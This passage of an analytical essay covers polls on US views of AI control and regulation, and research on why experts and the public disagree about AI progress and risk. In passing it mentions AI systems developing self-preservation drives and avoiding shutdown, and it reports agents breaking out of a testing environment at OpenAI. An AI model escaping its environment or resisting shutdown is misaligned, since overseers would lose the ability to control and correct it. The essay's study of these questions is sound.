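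In YouGov's spring survey, 75% wanted more regulation and 4% wanted less, with 11% unsure. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. The evidence on support for halting development is mixed. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, but CBS News concluded that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it.

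AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has some of the most relevant questions on control. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June through online opt-in panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It found that:

- 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch (8–9% not sure)
- 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it (9% not sure)
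- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it (10% not sure)

These numbers probably overstate how firmly people hold these views. Respondents could only agree or disagree with each statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement that sounds reasonable. The second statement also combines a belief about risk with a demand on Congress. None of the three mentions a drawback, such as slower medical advances or China taking the lead. The results do show that very few voters object in principle to making control a condition of building more powerful AI. In a self-improvement loop, that condition would require a laboratory to show that it could control each new model before building it.

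### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters to choose between policies, and support for a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe depended heavily on the alternative. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

Voters could give both answers without changing their minds. Somebody who likes standards best, a ban second and no rules least will choose a ban over no rules, but standards over a ban. The 63% mostly measures opposition to having no rules, which is also how the institute interprets it.

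Two polls from September are harder to explain in this way. They reached different levels of support for a pause only days apart:

| Poll | What respondents could choose | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same ban, or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards | 13% |
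| Data for Progress, September | Support or oppose a pause together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | About 7% (the remainder) |
| Public First for Politico, September | Pause development, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue | 22% |

In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the Sanders and Casar bill. Common Dreams reported the result the day after Coxon resigned, so most of the interviews probably took place before his warning spread. Politico polled afterwards and found support 20 points lower. If the warning had been the main influence, support should have been higher. The wording more likely explains the gap, although Politico also surveyed adults in general rather than likely voters. The bill would pause development only until a new regulator had set rules, which sounds more limited than simply pausing. It also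 combined two measures, so the 68% doesn't measure support for either one alone.

Offering a middle option has a similar effect. When YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31% supported this, 40% opposed it and 30% weren't sure. The AI Policy Institute included the option of letting states act until Congress did. Half chose it, 16% wanted to bar state laws and 14% weren't sure.

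People who know a subject well usually have an opinion before a pollster asks, but many people asked about an unfamiliar subject form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind, much of it from the question itself. The AI Policy Institute's option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. A respondent who had never considered AI evading control would have learned of the danger and a proposed remedy in the same sentence. The same person might answer differently a week later, after seeing a news report about AI and a new medicine.

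Pollsters also differ in how they treat people who have no opinion. The Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, counted "not sure" responses separately on questions that offered that option. On other questions, it put telephone respondents who said they didn't know in the same "no answer" category as those who refused. Without a "not sure" option, some people with no opinion will choose one of the answers anyway.

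That could explain part of the gap between the 45% in YouGov's spring survey who were concerned about extinction and the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll. In YouGov's survey, 18% weren't sure. Even if all of them had said they were concerned, the total would have been only 63%, so something else must explain the rest. A "potential threat" to survival is easier to worry about than the end of the human race, and the polls were six months apart, with the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation in between.

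Party seems to matter more when a question is about slowing companies down than when it is about keeping control of AI. Democrats and Republicans were only five points apart on the off switch, at 88% and 83%. But about three quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that the pace of AI was too fast, and Politico's poll found 58% support for a pause on the left and 44% on the right.

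Polls disagree about whether older or younger people are more concerned about AI. In June, the AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In October, AP-NORC reported more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Gallup found that young adults have become more sceptical, which suggests that some of this reversal reflects a real change in opinion, but the questions were too different to tell how much.

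Pollsters could measure how stable opinions on self-improvement are. They could describe the loop neutrally, ask how likely and how worrying people find it, and let them answer "don't know". They could then give randomly chosen respondents an argument for or against limits and ask everyone again two weeks later. If the people who read no argument gave different answers the second time, their first answers were probably not settled opinions.

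## Why informed and uninformed people react differently

Informed and uninformed people differ both in how fast they expect AI to progress and in how much they fear it, and those who expect faster progress don't necessarily fear AI more. Many Americans worry about AI but expect it to improve slowly, while superforecasters tend to expect faster progress and worry less. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks nine years sooner than the public did. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which a group of mostly superforecasters estimated in 2023 that the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was only 0.12%.

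Informed people also disagree with each other. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the predictions of company leaders such as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk with the slower progress the average expert expects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

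Being informed can mean knowing how models work, what unreleased models can do, or what might go wrong, and many people know only one of these. Almost all of the experts Field surveyed knew basic machine learning. But 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

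Some explanations for the differences have more support than others. Researchers have directly tested whether people underestimate exponential growth in AI and whether arguments about risk change their minds. Some direct evidence also indicates that access to internal data matters. The effects of using older models and of seeing the risk as remote are much less certain, because the evidence for these comes from analogies or from surveys that can't isolate a cause.

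### What insiders can see

METR's researchers changed their minds about Anthropic's pace after seeing confidential data. This is the best evidence on how access to information affects people's views, because the same people were involved before and after, so differences in who enters the field can't explain the change.

However, access also brought METR's researchers closer to Anthropic. According to thezvi, the two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR met its staff often, collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR's researchers might have changed their minds because of the data, discussions with well-informed colleagues, or both. Outsiders can't easily tell which, since Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence.

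Insiders can also do more with the same model. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, says that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on their AI systems as ordinary users do. That figure is very rough, but the point is reasonable. Someone who asks a chatbot one question at a time gets little idea of what thousands of agents could do on a research project.

METR's report surprised many people even though company leaders had already said publicly that progress was speeding up, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain the surprise. thezvi argues that anyone who changed their forecast a lot had probably made a mistake beforehand. That is too harsh on people who had good reasons to discount what the companies said, but it suggests that reactions depend on trust in the companies as well as access to data.

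The use of older and free models is a weaker explanation. People who judged AI mainly by outdated tools should underestimate what it can do now, but in YouGov's spring survey, many Americans already rated AI above professional programmers. Americans as a group also expected little change in ten years. On the forecasting panel, the public's forecasts for software tasks were close to the experts' in the short term and fell well behind only over longer periods. Most of this gap therefore seems to come from expectations about improvement, not from beliefs about current models.

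Experience with AI could still affect how people feel about it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concerns about AI were linked to their use of a language model, their trust in science, and their preference for precaution over unrestricted innovation. These links don't show that using AI changes people's views, because people who are less worried may be more willing to try it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to use either a leading agent or an old free chatbot for a month, then comparing their forecasts.

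### Different ideas of self-improvement

Some disagreement about self-improvement comes from defining the term differently. Suppose everyone agrees that AI helps to write training code but that no AI designs its successor without people. If 60% of researchers and 20% of the public count help with code as self-improvement, researchers will be three times as likely as the public to say in a poll that self-improving AI already exists, even though the two groups agree on the facts.

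The evidence of this problem among researchers is direct. About a quarter of those in the Cybernews survey said that a self-improving system already existed, and AI Impacts got dates 56 years apart when it asked about every task and about every occupation. The evidence for the public is less direct. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Robert Wiblin that a notable share of people's open-ended answers about AI risk mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Someone who pictures a machine from a film may not recognise self-improvement in a laboratory where agents run experiments and people approve the results.

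Experts also differ in how they picture AI. In Field's survey, those who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that its risks were overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they took catastrophic risks more seriously. These views also tended to be correlated with how soon respondents wanted AI that is better at science than the best human scientists.

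A shared definition wouldn't resolve this kind of disagreement, because two people could agree on what a self-improving system is while one imagines more productive software and the other a competitor.

### Trouble with exponential growth

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a yearly series in which each number was about 2.7 times the one before and asked them to extend it to the tenth year. The correct answer was about 22,000, but 90% of them answered less than half that.

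*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a follow-up to that study, describes people's answers with a simple formula. If the true growth factor is e^b, they behave as if it were:

perceived growth factor = α × e^(βb)

Here α was 1 or slightly higher and β was typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would expect something that doubles every year to double only once in five years, when it would really grow 32-fold. The table applies the same error to METR's time horizons, starting from 12 hours and assuming that the horizon continues to double every five months:

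| Time from now | Horizon if the trend continues | Horizon that people would expect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 24 hours | 14 hours |
| 15 months | 96 hours | 18 hours |
| 30 months | 768 hours | 28 hours |

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and treats it as a reminder that experienced researchers also underestimate exponential growth. But the general finding doesn't depend on that study. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but often underestimated exponential curves, so they weren't simply bad at reading graphs.

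How researchers present the numbers also affects how well people predict growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* describes an experiment during the Covid-19 pandemic in which 122 participants underestimated growth most when charts showed a more advanced epidemic on an ordinary scale. Their predictions were much more accurate with a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that the error was also much smaller when the numbers went down instead of up.

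In experiments by Nathan Meikle, a business professor, exponential growth bias led people to underestimate AI's capabilities (University of Kansas, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*). Participants also rejected unpleasant consequences of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the rate of progress themselves.

A Covid experiment found that people similarly failed to apply their own forecasts. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants estimated how many cases there would be under fast and slow growth, and how many cases slowing the growth would prevent. The number prevented should equal the difference between the two forecasts, but 66% of participants in one version and 76% in another gave a smaller number. Teaching people to calculate exponential growth may therefore not be enough to make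 them accept what the calculation implies.

This bias is a good explanation for part of why the public forecasts slow progress, but the forecasts don't prove that it is the cause. If the length of tasks that AI can do reliably doubles every five months, the panel's answers about eight-hour tasks correspond to a β of about 0.05 for the public, 0.13 for experts and 0.25 for superforecasters. But some respondents may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow, since many trends that look exponential at first later level off.

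Being well informed doesn't remove the bias either. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that researchers have found it even in people with advanced mathematical training.

### Distrust and distance

People also have good reasons to be suspicious of dramatic claims. METR published its assessment about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market debut, where the company was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation, according to Salvaggio. He points out that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and he calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. ETV Bharat adds that Amodei had named METR in his September essay as a suitable outside evaluator for AI companies. Readers who can't see the evidence have to consider who benefits from the conclusion, though none of this shows that the assessment is wrong.

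Two reasonable people can react very differently to the same company announcement if they trust the company to different degrees. Suppose both initially think there is a 20% chance that a company has doubled its pace of research, and a 90% chance that it would announce this if it were true. One thinks the company would have only a 10% chance of making the claim if it were false, so the announcement should raise that person's belief to 69%. The other puts that chance at 60%, so their belief should rise to only 27%.

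Distrust could also explain why many people worry about AI while expecting slow progress. Someone may think both that a company exaggerates what its technology can do and that the company can't be trusted to control it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust in government and in AI companies predicts support for slowing AI. Even if distrustful people are more likely to support slowing AI, that wouldn't show that distrust makes people doubt self-improvement.

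The idea that the risk seems too remote has less support. Americans worry more about fake videos and lost jobs than about extinction, which fits this idea, but they may instead think extinction is less likely. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that makes the risk seem closer without making it seem more likely.

The nearest analogy comes from research on the coronavirus pandemic. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) reduced people's bias about exponential growth, which earlier researchers had found difficult. They suggest, but did not test, that people were more willing to learn because the virus threatened them personally and was constantly in the news. If they are right, similar lessons about AI might have less effect on people who see it as a distant problem.

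### How experts could be mistaken

The people closest to AI could be the ones who are wrong. Those who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, and those who think it dangerous are more likely to work on safety. Their opinions may therefore have led them to their jobs, not the other way round. Field's experts gave very different answers depending on where they worked, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

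| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Safety researchers expected more from existing methods and were also more worried. They may have learned something the others had missed, or they may have chosen safety work because they already held these views. At most about ten took part, and most came from a single fellowship programme, so their answers may not represent the field.

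The table gives mixed evidence that financial interest explains people's views. People in industry had the least faith in existing methods, though they should have had the most if they exaggerated progress because they benefit from it. But they were also the most likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, a belief that would suit their interests. The industry group was small and wasn't limited to leading AI companies. In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at AI companies were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were, but their access to internal work could explain this just as well as financial interest.

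Some of what the companies say is also hard to dismiss as advertising. A claim that research has doubled in speed may attract investors, but a warning that a company can't yet control its future products invites regulation and frightens customers, even if it might also make those products seem powerful.

People who work with AI every day can also misjudge it. Developers in METR's 2025 trial, for example, mistakenly thought AI had sped them up. A researcher who watches agents take over coding may assume too easily that they will take over choosing research questions next.

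Shared assumptions could reinforce these mistakes. In its 2023 project on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both concerned and sceptical participants would learn a lot from knowing whether their peers had changed their minds. Learning from well-informed colleagues is sensible, but if everyone in a group does it, many people who agree may be relying on the same few arguments.

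### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

That project is the most careful attempt so far to find out why informed people disagree about AI risk. It used adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 experts in the field who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and discussing the issues online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

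| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| When AI will replace people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

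The difference between the groups' estimates fell from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants also said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their estimates.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. This counts against Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from real disagreement. In his survey, 15% of experts familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But experts who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to reject the view that risks are overstated,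 but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

The forecasters mostly agreed that very capable AI would arrive this century but disagreed about what would happen next, including how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, whether it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. Sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. It also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

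One reader of the results commented that such arguments probably aren't strong enough if they don't persuade people with good forecasting records. That is a reasonable challenge, but those records may not be a good guide to AI. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters in an earlier tournament gave only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that later occurred. The experts also badly underestimated near-term progress.

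Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. But sceptics said real demonstrations would affect them more than theory. Agents have since broken out of a testing environment at OpenAI, so the same people would be worth asking again.

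The project has clear limits. Its 22 participants took part because they disagreed strongly, which may have made them unusually hard to persuade. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community referred the concerned participants. The main question was also about catastrophe, not whether AI would improve itself. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later presented the work in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

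Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers who took part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. So the deadlock over AI doesn't show that either side is unusually stubborn.

### What happens when people learn more

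Newcomers seem easier to influence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

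Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Their average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the change depended on how much they said they already knew:

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
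| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for self-described experts comes from only two people who lowered their estimates, so it could easily be chance. The larger effect on newcomers is better supported. Before the event, though, people who knew more about the arguments gave estimates similar to those of people who knew less, so the effect on newcomers isn't evidence that people naturally become more worried as they learn.

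The survey also cannot show how much of the change came from the arguments, because the event had no comparison group and some people may have felt pressure to agree after an hour with a persuasive speaker. The audience was also unusually worried from the start. AI researchers' median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%.

Field randomly assigned his experts one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including a vivid scenario about AI in the near future, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but he found no clear effect of the readings. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result fits the Harvard finding that people who know the subject well don't change their minds much after a brief argument.

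Correcting a specific mistake may work better than presenting a general argument. In one of their Covid experiments, Lammers and colleagues told participants that infections were doubling every three days and asked how many there would be after 15 days. Some participants answered directly, while others first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Those who worked in steps gave final estimates 173% higher and were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from working through what those facts implied.

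A similar exercise with AI trends might raise the public's forecasts and increase support for limits. But infections were doubling every three days at the time, whereas forecasters disagree about how long current AI trends will last. An exercise that shows only what happens if a trend continues could lead people who underestimate AI progress to overestimate it instead. Participants would also need to work through cases in which research gets harder or computing power runs short.

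Confidence can also grow faster than knowledge. After about an hour at the Harvard event, people who had known little about the arguments rated their confidence in their estimates 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale, the largest increase of any group. A sceptical speaker might have left them just as confident but less worried.
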